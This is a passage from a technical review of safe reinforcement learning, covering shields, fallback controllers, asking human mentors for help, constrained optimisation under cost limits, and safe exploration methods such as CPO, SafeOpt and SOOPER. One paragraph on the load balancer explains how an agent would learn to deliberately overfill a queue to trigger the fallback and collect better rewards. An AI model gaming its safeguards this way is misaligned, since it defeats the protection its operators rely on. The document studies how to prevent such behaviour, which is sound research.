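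Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get stronger guarantees by collecting the data before the agent starts to learn. They sample every action in every state and compute a range for each outcome's probability that contains the true value with high confidence. If an outcome never occurs in the samples, their formula gives an upper bound on its probability of about 31% after 10 samples, 0.37% after 1,000 and 0.018% after 20,000, at 95% confidence for that single probability. The bounds are looser in practice because the 95% confidence has to cover all the probabilities together.

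Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges and gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, so that the average, weighted by the states' worst-case probabilities, doesn't exceed its remaining budget. This also avoids the two-room problem. Before the coin toss, an agent with a 50% budget has to commit to a budget for each room, such as 100% for the first and 0% for the second. These budgets determine what the shield allows in each room, regardless of what the agent would have done in the other.

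Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state, on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including a Pacman game. With the fewest samples, they sometimes couldn't build a shield because no policy met the safety limit under the worst-case probabilities. With somewhat more, the agents were safe but earned low rewards. As the samples increased further, their rewards rose towards those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned good rewards, but frequently failed to meet the safety limit on small and medium samples. The safety measurements came from only 15 episodes per configuration, averaged over three runs, so they can't detect rare failures, and the theoretical guarantee is better evidence of safety.

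The samples came from a simulator, where testing a dangerous action harms nobody. Trying every action 20,000 times in every state of a live system would be the unrestricted exploration that the shield is supposed to prevent. If the simulator's probabilities differ from the live system's, the stated confidence doesn't apply to the live system.

Neither method protects against a kind of failure that the model leaves out. Brorholt and colleagues need a complete list of possible transitions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't, but they have to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists, because no number of samples can rule out an arbitrarily rare one. The methods therefore only reduce the circularity. The agent and its shield can learn how likely a known failure is, but people still have to supply either the list of transitions or the minimum probability.

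### Large systems, hidden states and missing tools

The number of states in a model grows very quickly with the size of the system. If each of ten servers can be working, slow or down, the model has 3^10, or 59,049, states. Adding a queue of 0 to 99 requests at each server multiplies that by 100^10. The largest model Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states, and the largest Brorholt and colleagues tested had 2,000.

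Engineers can make a model smaller by keeping only what matters for safety. In the server example, five states are enough only if the servers are interchangeable. If one server holds the only copy of some data, the shield can't determine from the number of running servers whether it is safe to take one down.

A shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Suppose the monitoring system reports four running servers, but one of them has frozen. The shield then allows the agent to take another down. That leaves two servers, or one if another crashes, so the action can put the system in a lost state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state. If it can't, a cautious shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the measurements. When either three or four servers might be running, the shield allows the agent only to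 bring one back, so the agent may have to wait a long time before it can install an update.

Pranger and Könighofer argue that the main obstacle to using shields has been a lack of convenient tools. Their earlier program, Tempest, computes shields for probabilistic systems, but people mostly ran it from the command line, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly work in Python. These researchers had to read Tempest's lookup table and write their own code to connect it to the agent. With the new library, tempestpy, this takes a few lines of Python. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a threshold, and the library calculates the risk of each action once, before training begins.

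The models are also hard to write, and many reinforcement learning researchers don't know the specialised languages for them. For a set of simple grid worlds, Pranger and Könighofer's software now generates the model automatically. In one of these worlds, an agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents without a shield learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. Agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early.

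For a data centre, engineers would still have to write the model by hand, and also a function that translates real measurements into the model's states. An error in that function can make the shield misidentify the current state and apply the rule for a different one. Tempest stores every state individually, so it currently works only for small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation.

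## Handing control to a safe policy or a person

Engineers who can't model a system in enough detail to build a shield may still have a simple controller they trust. They can let the agent run the system while conditions look normal and switch to that controller, called the fallback policy, when the system nears danger. They don't have to predict the result of every action, but they need to recognise danger early and have a fallback policy that can get the system out of it.

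### A load balancer with training wheels

Mao and colleagues compare this arrangement to training wheels, which let a bicycle wobble but stop it from falling over. They made three additions to their learned load balancer.

The first is a safety condition, which counts the system as safe while every server's queue is shorter than 100 requests. The danger is that requests keep arriving faster than the servers can answer them, but this is hard to measure directly. The researchers used queue length instead because the queues of an overloaded service will eventually pass any threshold.

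The second is the fallback policy, which sends each request to the server with the shortest queue and never sends hedged copies. It is a mediocre load balancer, and its slowest responses take a long time because a request stuck on a slow server has no copy running elsewhere. But it will eventually drain the queues from any state the agent leaves behind, as long as the servers together can process requests faster than they arrive. It keeps control until every queue is empty, because if it handed control back when the longest queue fell to 99, the agent could push the system over the threshold again almost at once.

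The third is a penalty for triggering the fallback. The agent now tries to minimise

Σ (t_i − t_{i−1}) × M_i + β × Σ (t_i − t_{i−1}) × F_i

where the first sum is the total response time, as before, and F_i is 1 when the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set β to 500. If 40 requests are waiting and 10 milliseconds pass, the agent normally loses 0.4 request-seconds. With the fallback in control it loses another 5, as if 500 more requests were waiting.

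Without this penalty, the agent would learn to trigger the fallback. An untrained agent picks servers and timeouts more or less at random, and the shortest-queue rule does much better, so the agent would earn better rewards by quickly overfilling a queue and letting the fallback take over. Training would reinforce whatever actions overfilled the queue, and the agent might never learn to balance the load itself. With the penalty, once the agent stops triggering the fallback, the second sum is zero and only the response time is left to improve.

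Mao and colleagues also used the fallback to control exploration. If it activates after being idle for 500,000 actions, the workload has probably changed, so the training software makes the agent's choices more random, then reduces the randomness slightly after every action. The researchers doubt that these hand-tuned rules would work elsewhere, partly because exploration can cause the violations that trigger more exploration.

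### What the theorem covers

Mao and colleagues prove that the restriction doesn't prevent the agent from learning the best policy, as long as that policy never enters a bad state. In the restricted problem, an agent that enters the set of bad states stays there forever with a reward of minus infinity. This makes policies that enter bad states worse and leaves the others unchanged, so if the best policy for the original problem never enters a bad state, it is also the best policy for the restricted problem.

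The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it, and it sets no limit on the number of violations during training. It also describes a harsher problem than the one the agent faced in the experiment, where the penalty was finite and the fallback brought the system back. An agent could therefore still benefit from a second of fallback if that saved more than 500 request-seconds of waiting.

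Strictly, the condition fails in the experiment too. Requests arrived at random, so there was always a tiny chance that a thousand would arrive almost at once and push at least one of the ten queues to 100. No policy could therefore be guaranteed to avoid B. The theorem is a reason to think that a sensible threshold does little harm, but engineers still have to choose one. If the best policy for a busy hour lets a queue briefly reach 120, a threshold of 100 will teach the agent to avoid that policy.

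### The experiment

Mao and colleagues ran a proof-of-concept test with ten simulated servers of different speeds. While the agent was learning, they increased the share of small requests, then doubled the rate at which requests arrived, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds, all without warning.

After each change, the agent's old policy soon pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. While the agent adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. In a separate run without the fallback, the agent sent too many hedged copies and chose servers badly, and response times were growing without limit within the first 1% of the experiment. The protected agent also broke the safety condition regularly in early training, but its response times rarely exceeded 100 milliseconds. It could learn from its mistakes because the system kept recovering.

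Response times under the learned policies were 9.8% lower than under the best fixed rule for the first workload and 11.5% lower for the third. These figures may overstate the benefit of learning, because the fixed rules used timeouts of either 5 or 50 milliseconds, the two extremes available to the agent, and an engineer might have done better with a value in between.

Mao and colleagues write that the learned agent never performs worse than the fallback. That can't be true at every moment, because the fallback takes over only after the agent has let a queue reach 100. The fallback limits how bad performance gets, which is a weaker but still useful guarantee.

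The fallback also slows learning. The agent's training method requires data from the agent's own choices, so the researchers had to discard the data recorded while the fallback was in control. This can be a large share of the data just after a workload change, when the agent most needs to learn.

### From Simplex to recovery policies

Control engineers had the basic idea long before this. The Simplex architecture pairs a complicated, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one, and switches to the simple one when the system gets too close to danger. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) name it in *RECREG* as one of the ideas behind shielding. It is especially useful for learned controllers because engineers have to verify only the simple controller, so the learned policy can be any neural network.

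The switching rule can also be more precise than a fixed threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts from a backup controller and a region of states where that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The agent may leave this region as long as the backup controller could bring the system back.

Before each action, software predicts where the action would take the system, and where the backup would then take it over the next N steps. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates each prediction's uncertainty. This uncertainty is large where the agent has little experience. The agent's action goes ahead only if the whole range of likely states stays within the safety limits and ends inside the backup's region. Otherwise, the backup acts.

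The permitted risks add up over the steps. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, each of an episode's 1,000 steps could carry a 0.01% chance of failure, so the theory guaranteed safety in at least 90% of episodes. Goodall reports a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training on all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs each. But violations occurred early in training, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate. The guarantee assumes an accurate model, so it doesn't cover this early period, when a live system would be most at risk.

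The hopping robot also shows that a backup controller can keep a system safe while preventing it from learning. The controller could only hold the robot near a balanced position, and the region it could keep safe was so small that it intervened at every step, so the learned policy never had control. The robot had a perfect safety record and scored exactly 1,000 points, the maximum for staying upright.

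A backup that the agent learns might cover a larger region. An earlier method, Recovery RL, trains one policy for the task and another for getting back to safety. When Recovery RL overrides an action, it records the result under the agent's original proposal. Goodall and Belardinelli criticise this because it can mislead the agent, just as a post-shield can, so the agent may keep proposing dangerous actions. Mao and colleagues solved a similar problem with a penalty. RECREG instead gives every rejected proposal a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards can't be negative.

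RECREG also trains its own backup policy, with the sole aim of minimising the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If engineers know the exact transition probabilities, the agent is protected from the start. If software has to estimate them, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times that grows with

(H / ε)² × the number of states

where H is how many steps ahead the software must look and ε is the permitted error. With H at 10 and ε at 0.01, this is a million times the number of states, before any constants. In small simulated worlds, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case and missed mostly in the larger ones. On a live system, though, a backup that has to learn what danger looks like brings back the problem of the first accident.

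### Learning from an advisor's choices

A person can provide the missing knowledge without writing it down. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor at each step. If it delegates, the advisor acts, and the agent observes the action and the result.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it takes the best action with at least some small probability. This is a weaker condition than in an earlier proof, which, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires an advisor that is more likely to choose the best action than any other.

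An agent can quickly learn a lot from a sane advisor. In Kosoy's pair of environments, one of two actions leads to a trap, and the agent doesn't know which and can't safely find out by trial. It delegates once, and the advisor takes action a. A sane advisor would never do this if a led to the trap, so the agent can rule out that environment and take a itself from then on.

The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. After every observation, the algorithm updates the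 probability of each hypothesis and drops any that become too unlikely.

The guarantee depends on the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Regret grows at most as the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of delegations at most as the horizon to the power ¼. Ignoring constants, the agent would delegate 10 times with a horizon of 10,000 steps and 100 times with a horizon of 100 million. Over time the agent asks for help very rarely, and it can eventually perform much better than its advisor, who may choose the best action only occasionally.

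The constants are large, however. With 100 hypotheses, one factor alone multiplies the bound on delegations by 1,000. The agent may also drop the true hypothesis by chance, so the protection is only probable. Kosoy's proof assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the engineers have to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

### How often the agent has to ask

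A live system may never be in exactly the same state twice, so an agent has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to one it has asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem for an agent whose only aim is to avoid disaster. If μ_t is the probability of getting through step t safely, the agent tries to maximise

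μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

which is the probability of getting through all T steps. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. It never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, and the goal is for this total to approach zero as T grows.

The key assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

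|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (the distance between x and x′)

Using advice meant for a slightly different situation can therefore add only a slight risk, and L sets how fast that risk grows with the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose a line of situations is divided into 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. If L is 1, a wrong choice causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes around 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe throughout. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent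 whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent needs to know the set of possible patterns, and under one version of the theorem the situations mustn't cluster too tightly. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one according to the weights. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

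How quickly they do so depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on the added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these values:

| Measurements (n) | Steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps with a question, T = 1 billion | Added risk of catastrophe, T = 1 million |
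|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% | 52% |

These figures come from upper bounds, so an agent whose situations stay close together might ask for help much less often. But Mao and colleagues' load balancer observes 20 numbers, so n is 20, and the bound guarantees almost nothing within any realistic time.

An agent that only avoids disaster might do nothing useful. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a system where some changes are permanent. They measure regret by comparing the rewards the agent earns with those the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that falls into a trap no longer counts as a success. Average regret per step and the rate of questions to the mentor both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states.

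Unlike Kosoy's method, theirs doesn't need a list of hypotheses about the environment or a finite number of states. But it measures the agent's performance only against the mentor's, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance with a mediocre advisor. Their regret bound also worsens quickly as the number of measurements grows.

### When the fallback cannot save the system

All of this assumes there is something safe to switch to. Mao and colleagues point out that self-driving vehicles have no fallback guaranteed to be safe. A car on a motorway can't fall back on a simple rule like "stop", because stopping may cause a crash. Likewise, stopping a language-model agent halfway through a database migration may leave some records in the old format and some in the new.

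A good fallback can also fail outside the conditions it was built for. If requests arrive faster than the servers can complete them, the backlog grows even under the shortest-queue rule. The operator would have to refuse requests or add servers, which the fallback doesn't do.

In other cases, the switch comes too late. The proof of Mao and colleagues' theorem includes "doomed" states, where every action risks leading to a bad state sooner or later. In the earlier example with four servers, a service with one running server was already doomed, although it hadn't yet broken its safety rule. A fallback that took over at that point couldn't rule out a crash of the last server.

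Engineers therefore have to set the threshold well short of the real limit. In the load-balancing experiment, queues went past 100 before the fallback could bring them down. Monitoring delays add to the overshoot. If a queue grows by 80 requests a second and the measurements are five seconds old, it may already be 400 requests past the threshold when the switch happens. An earlier threshold provides more margin but gives the agent less freedom and less usable data. The hopping robot had no freedom and no usable data.

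### Slow and mistaken helpers

A person is usually a much slower fallback than a program. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers before the agent acts. But if a load balancer makes 100 decisions a second and an engineer takes 30 seconds to reply, 3,000 decisions are due before the reply arrives. Even if the load balancer asked about only 10% of its decisions, the rate in the first row of the table, the engineer would get ten questions a second.

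An agent that is about to change a database schema can wait for a person to respond, as long as nothing else depends on the change. When an agent runs a load balancer, waiting causes harm because requests pile up. Engineers can let an automatic fallback run the system until the person answers, but they then need both a safe fallback and a reliable person.

Mistakes by the advisor may be worse than delays. In every hypothesis Kosoy's algorithm considers, the advisor never takes a disastrous action, so the algorithm treats anything the advisor does as proof that the action is safe. If an operator once deletes the wrong table, the agent will discard every hypothesis in which that deletion was a disaster, and may later repeat it without asking.

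Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of acting safely at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe, and an agent that does as well meets the guarantee. They argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period, and that without one, it may be better not to use such an agent.

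The agent can also fail to ask because it doesn't recognise that a situation is new. For example, a test database and a database of customer records may have the same tables and nearly the same name. If the agent's measurements barely distinguish them, the mentor's permission to empty the test database will appear to cover the customer database too. The assumption about similar situations then holds only with a very large L, which makes the guarantee useless, and the agent can't discover this from the answers it already has.

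## Learning under a risk budget

When a harm is tolerable in small amounts, engineers can set a budget for it and let the agent learn freely within that budget. For example, the load balancer's hedged copies slow down the payroll program on the same servers, and a company might accept a few seconds of that delay in return for faster replies, but not several hours.

The standard way to state such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c, a number that measures harm at each step as the reward measures success, and a limit d. The agent has to

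maximise E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

subject to E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d

where E means the average over everything that could happen. In the payroll example, the cost is the seconds of delay, so a harm that the reward left out now counts. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning, which sets a limit on harm separately from the reward, the main formalism for safe exploration. With a limit, designers can specify the required level of safety directly. If they instead fold harm into the reward, they have to guess a penalty and can't check before training whether it will produce that level of safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei also prefer constraints to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can always return to earlier states,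 which rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs by the same methods they use to teach it rewards, and that costs may carry over better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is assembling.

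### A price that rises after violations

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, software measures the average cost and adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

The penalty weight rises when the risk is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero. The learning rate η sets how fast the weight changes.

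Suppose the load balancer sends copies of x requests in every 100. The copies save waiting time worth 20x − x² points an hour and delay the payroll by 10x seconds an hour. The limit is 25 seconds, so x should end up at 2.5. At a price of λ points per second, the agent does best with x = 10 − 5λ. If λ starts at zero, η is 0.01 and the agent adapts fully in each round, training goes like this:

| Round | Price λ | Copies per 100 requests | Payroll delay (limit 25 seconds) |
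|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 3.4 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 29.7 |

The excess delay halves each round, so the delay gets arbitrarily close to the 25-second limit but always exceeds it. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this. With η at 0.025, the penalty on delay overshoots, and the delay drops from 100 seconds to 6.3, then rises to 29.7 and falls to 23.8.

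The violations follow from the update rule. The penalty weight rises only when the measured cost exceeds the limit, so the agent has to break the limit before the rule corrects it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that this method guarantees the limit is met only for the policy it converges to, not for those the agent uses along the way.

One could start with a very high penalty weight and let it fall. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting weight of 1,000 with a simple simulated robot. The robot kept to its limit, but its reward could suffer substantially. A high starting weight also protects the agent only until the weight falls. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a narrower safe area. It stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned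 to run. Its violations then jumped, because the weight had been right for a robot that couldn't run, and the weight took time to adjust.

Fixing the penalty for unsafe behavior in advance is worse. In the same task, a fixed penalty of 1 produced robots that behaved very unsafely, and a penalty of 5 produced robots that never learned to earn any reward.

### Keeping each update within the limit

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the cost limit d, or close to it. At each update, CPO computes the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) from scratch. It uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the predictions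 get worse as the two diverge. If an update still exceeds the limit, the next one can ignore reward and only reduce cost.

They proved that the true cost after an ideal update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest permitted difference between the old and new policies, averaged over states. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With values that look typical, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. An engineer who set a limit of 25 would therefore be guaranteed only that the expected cost won't exceed 165.

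That is a worst case, and CPO did much better in the 2017 experiments, where simulated robots ran in circles without leaving a safe area or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. To leave some margin, Achiam and colleagues had added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

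### How the methods did on benchmarks

Two years later, a larger comparison using OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) reversed the ranking. *Safety Gym* is a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. By default, each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 against the risk budget. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

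Ray and colleagues tested two ordinary learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, then the same two with a Lagrangian price, and CPO. The scores below are averages over 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO gets 1:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit, after training | Cost per step, over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
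| TRPO with a price | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to staying within their cost limits, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, a co-author of the CPO paper, called this surprising. The safer agents earned two thirds to three quarters less reward. Their values in the last column are much higher than those in the column before it because the last column includes both costs within the limit and harm done during training.

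Recent results for CPO agree with the 2019 comparison. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit for long stretches of training on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to the OpenAI suite. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, two other established methods, PCPO and IPO, earned better rewards than its proposed method but never found a policy within the limit. The proposed method also broke the limit frequently, which the paper attributes to one of the method's settings. Both papers promote a rival method, so their comparisons may not show the older methods at their best.

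The Lagrangian methods have not solved the problem either. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026) reported on a Lagrangian version of PPO in a simulated driving task from another suite, Bullet Safety-Gym. Of 1,200 test episodes run after training, 20.8% counted as violations and 13.2% as catastrophes. With added signals from a model that interprets images and text, the catastrophe rate was 12.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

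### Paying for experiments out of past rewards

An operator who already has a decent policy may care less about an abstract limit than about not doing much worse than before. Wu and colleagues built this requirement into a method called conservative bandits in 2016. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and its choices don't change the system's state. One option is the baseline, which the operator already uses and understands. If the baseline earns μ per round, then after every round t the agent must satisfy

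total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ × t

With μ at 1 and α at 0.05, the agent must average a reward of at least 0.95 per round. Each baseline round earns 1, which adds 0.05 to a reserve, and each round that earns nothing takes out 0.95. After 200 baseline rounds the reserve is 10, so the agent can play 10 rounds that earn nothing and have 0.5 left, but an eleventh would break the rule.

An experiment's reward is unknown in advance, so the agent relies on pessimistic estimates from the data. Before each round, it adds such an estimate of the rewards so far to one of the next reward. If the total would still meet the requirement, the agent can try the option that looks most promising. Otherwise it uses the baseline. At the beginning, an untried option might earn nothing, so the agent has to play 19 baseline rounds before its first experiment. If trials then show with high confidence that the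 new option earns at least 0.9, using it again takes only 0.05 from the reserve, which a single baseline round replaces. The agent therefore soon needs far fewer baseline rounds between tests of a good option.

This limit applies at every moment, so an agent can't exceed it early and make up the losses later. But the reserve has no cap. After 2 million baseline rounds, the agent could earn nothing for more than 100,000 rounds in a row and still stay within the limit. For a load balancer making 100 decisions a second, that is about 17 minutes of failed service after five and a half hours of good service. Engineers could cap the reserve to prevent this.

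The arithmetic also assumes that a round can at worst earn nothing. But an agent can delete a database in one round, and no accumulated gain from slightly faster replies would offset that loss. Engineers have to block such actions outright and use the budget only for ordinary losses.

### Growing a set of safe settings

If one bad setting could damage equipment, the agent must establish that a setting is safe before trying it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, infers safety from measurements at neighbouring settings. The agent starts with at least one setting that engineers know to be safe. It models the unknown safety measurement with upper and lower confidence bounds, and tries only settings whose pessimistic bound is within the safety limit.

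Suppose an agent is looking for the most efficient speed for a pump, and vibration must not exceed 10 millimetres per second. Engineers know that 1,000 revolutions per minute is safe, and that vibration changes by at most 0.02 for each extra revolution per minute. Measurements are accurate to within 0.5. The agent measures a vibration of 4 at 1,000, so the true value is at most 4.5. That leaves a margin of 5.5, enough for a change of 275 revolutions per minute in either direction, so every speed from 725 to 1,275 is safe.

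The agent can now run the pump at 1,275. If it measures 6 there, the true value is at most 6.5, and the remaining margin of 3.5 extends the safe set to 1,450. A measurement of 9 at 1,450 extends it only to 1,475. There the agent measures 9.5, which could mean a true vibration of 10, so the safe set stops growing. Repeated measurements would narrow the error and extend the safe set by a few more revolutions, but not past the speed where the true vibration reaches 10.

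The pump may have a resonance at 1,600, where it shakes badly, but run smoothly and more efficiently at 2,000. The agent will never discover this on its own. Based on its data at 1,475, vibration at 2,000 could be as high as 20.5, and the agent can't work its way up to 2,000 without passing through unsafe speeds. It needs outside knowledge, for instance from an engineer who has run the pump at 2,000 and can add that speed to the starting set.

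Even where the safe regions connect, an agent that only maximizes reward may never reach the best setting. If a speed of 900 looks slightly more efficient than 1,275, the agent has no reason to try 1,275, and without trying it, the agent can't show that any speed beyond it is safe. SafeOpt therefore also tries settings that could enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt depends on knowing how fast the measurement can change from one setting to the next. If vibration near the resonance rises at 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.02, the agent will declare unsafe speeds safe.

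SafeOpt and its descendants work on real systems, but *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains that they suit controllers with only a few adjustable parameters, while a neural network has thousands or more. ActSafe learns a model of how the system behaves, with an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and judges a policy safe if its expected cost is within the limit under every model that still fits the data. The agent spends a fixed number of episodes following whichever safe policy should reveal the most about the system, then pursues reward.

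The theory guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and that the final policy is close to the best one reachable from the starting set. The agent cannot reach a better policy if getting there means passing through unsafe ones. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no costs while exploring but earned less reward in the end than agents that ignored the uncertainty. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. It then broke its limits far less than the alternatives did, though a live system might not survive those first 200,000 steps.

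### Starting from a cautious policy

Learning can start from a whole policy that is already safe. García and Fernández's method slightly varied the actions of a safe controller. Their agent remembered the situations the controller had handled, and the controller took over when a new situation was too different from all of them. The agent was perfectly safe but learned nothing without variation, and as variation increased, it learned more and crashed more often.

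*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more selective way of deciding when to hand over. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious and probably mediocre "prior policy", which engineers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior policy must keep the expected cost within the limit under every version of the system that the engineers consider possible at the start, so the less they know about the real system, the more cautious the policy must be.

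At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the software adds the cost so far in this episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and the prior policy handles everything afterwards. If the total is below the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has used 10, and we ignore discounting. If the estimate for the rest of the episode is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may act. If the estimate is 17, the total is 27 and the prior policy acts instead. Because the total includes the budget the agent has actually used, a careful start leaves more for later, and the agent can visit places the prior policy would avoid.

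The pessimism comes from a set of neural networks that each predict what the system will do next. Where their predictions differ, the software raises the estimated cost. As the agent collects data, the predictions converge and the prior policy takes over less often.

The agent does its riskier practice inside this learned model. A practice episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. This gives the agent a reason to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can safely do better itself. Mao and colleagues' penalty for triggering the fallback had a similar effect, but they had to choose its size by hand. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in two simulated tasks, the agents continued to incur high costs. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting places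 where the networks disagree, so it can learn what else is safe while working on its task, without ActSafe's separate phase.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the regret over N episodes, measured against the best safe policy, by a constant times

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system and itself grows with N. If Γ stood still, a hundred times as many episodes would mean at most ten times the regret, so the average per episode would fall to a tenth. In fact the bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is true for very smooth systems but not for all.

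The proofs require a safe prior policy, smooth behaviour with a known maximum rate of change, uncertainty ranges that contain the true values, and a fresh start after each episode. A robot on a test track can go back to the starting line, but a company's production database can't be reset in this way.

In their main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained agents in one version of a simulated task, then had them continue learning in a version with different physics. They used five such tasks, with five runs each, and compared SOOPER with a Lagrangian-style method, another constrained method, CRPO, and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy. All started from the same prior policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and it achieved at least as much reward as any other method that stayed safe. It also stayed within the limit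 when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

They then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its average costs stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, about ten minutes of recorded driving, or 25,000 steps, were enough to train a usable prior policy.

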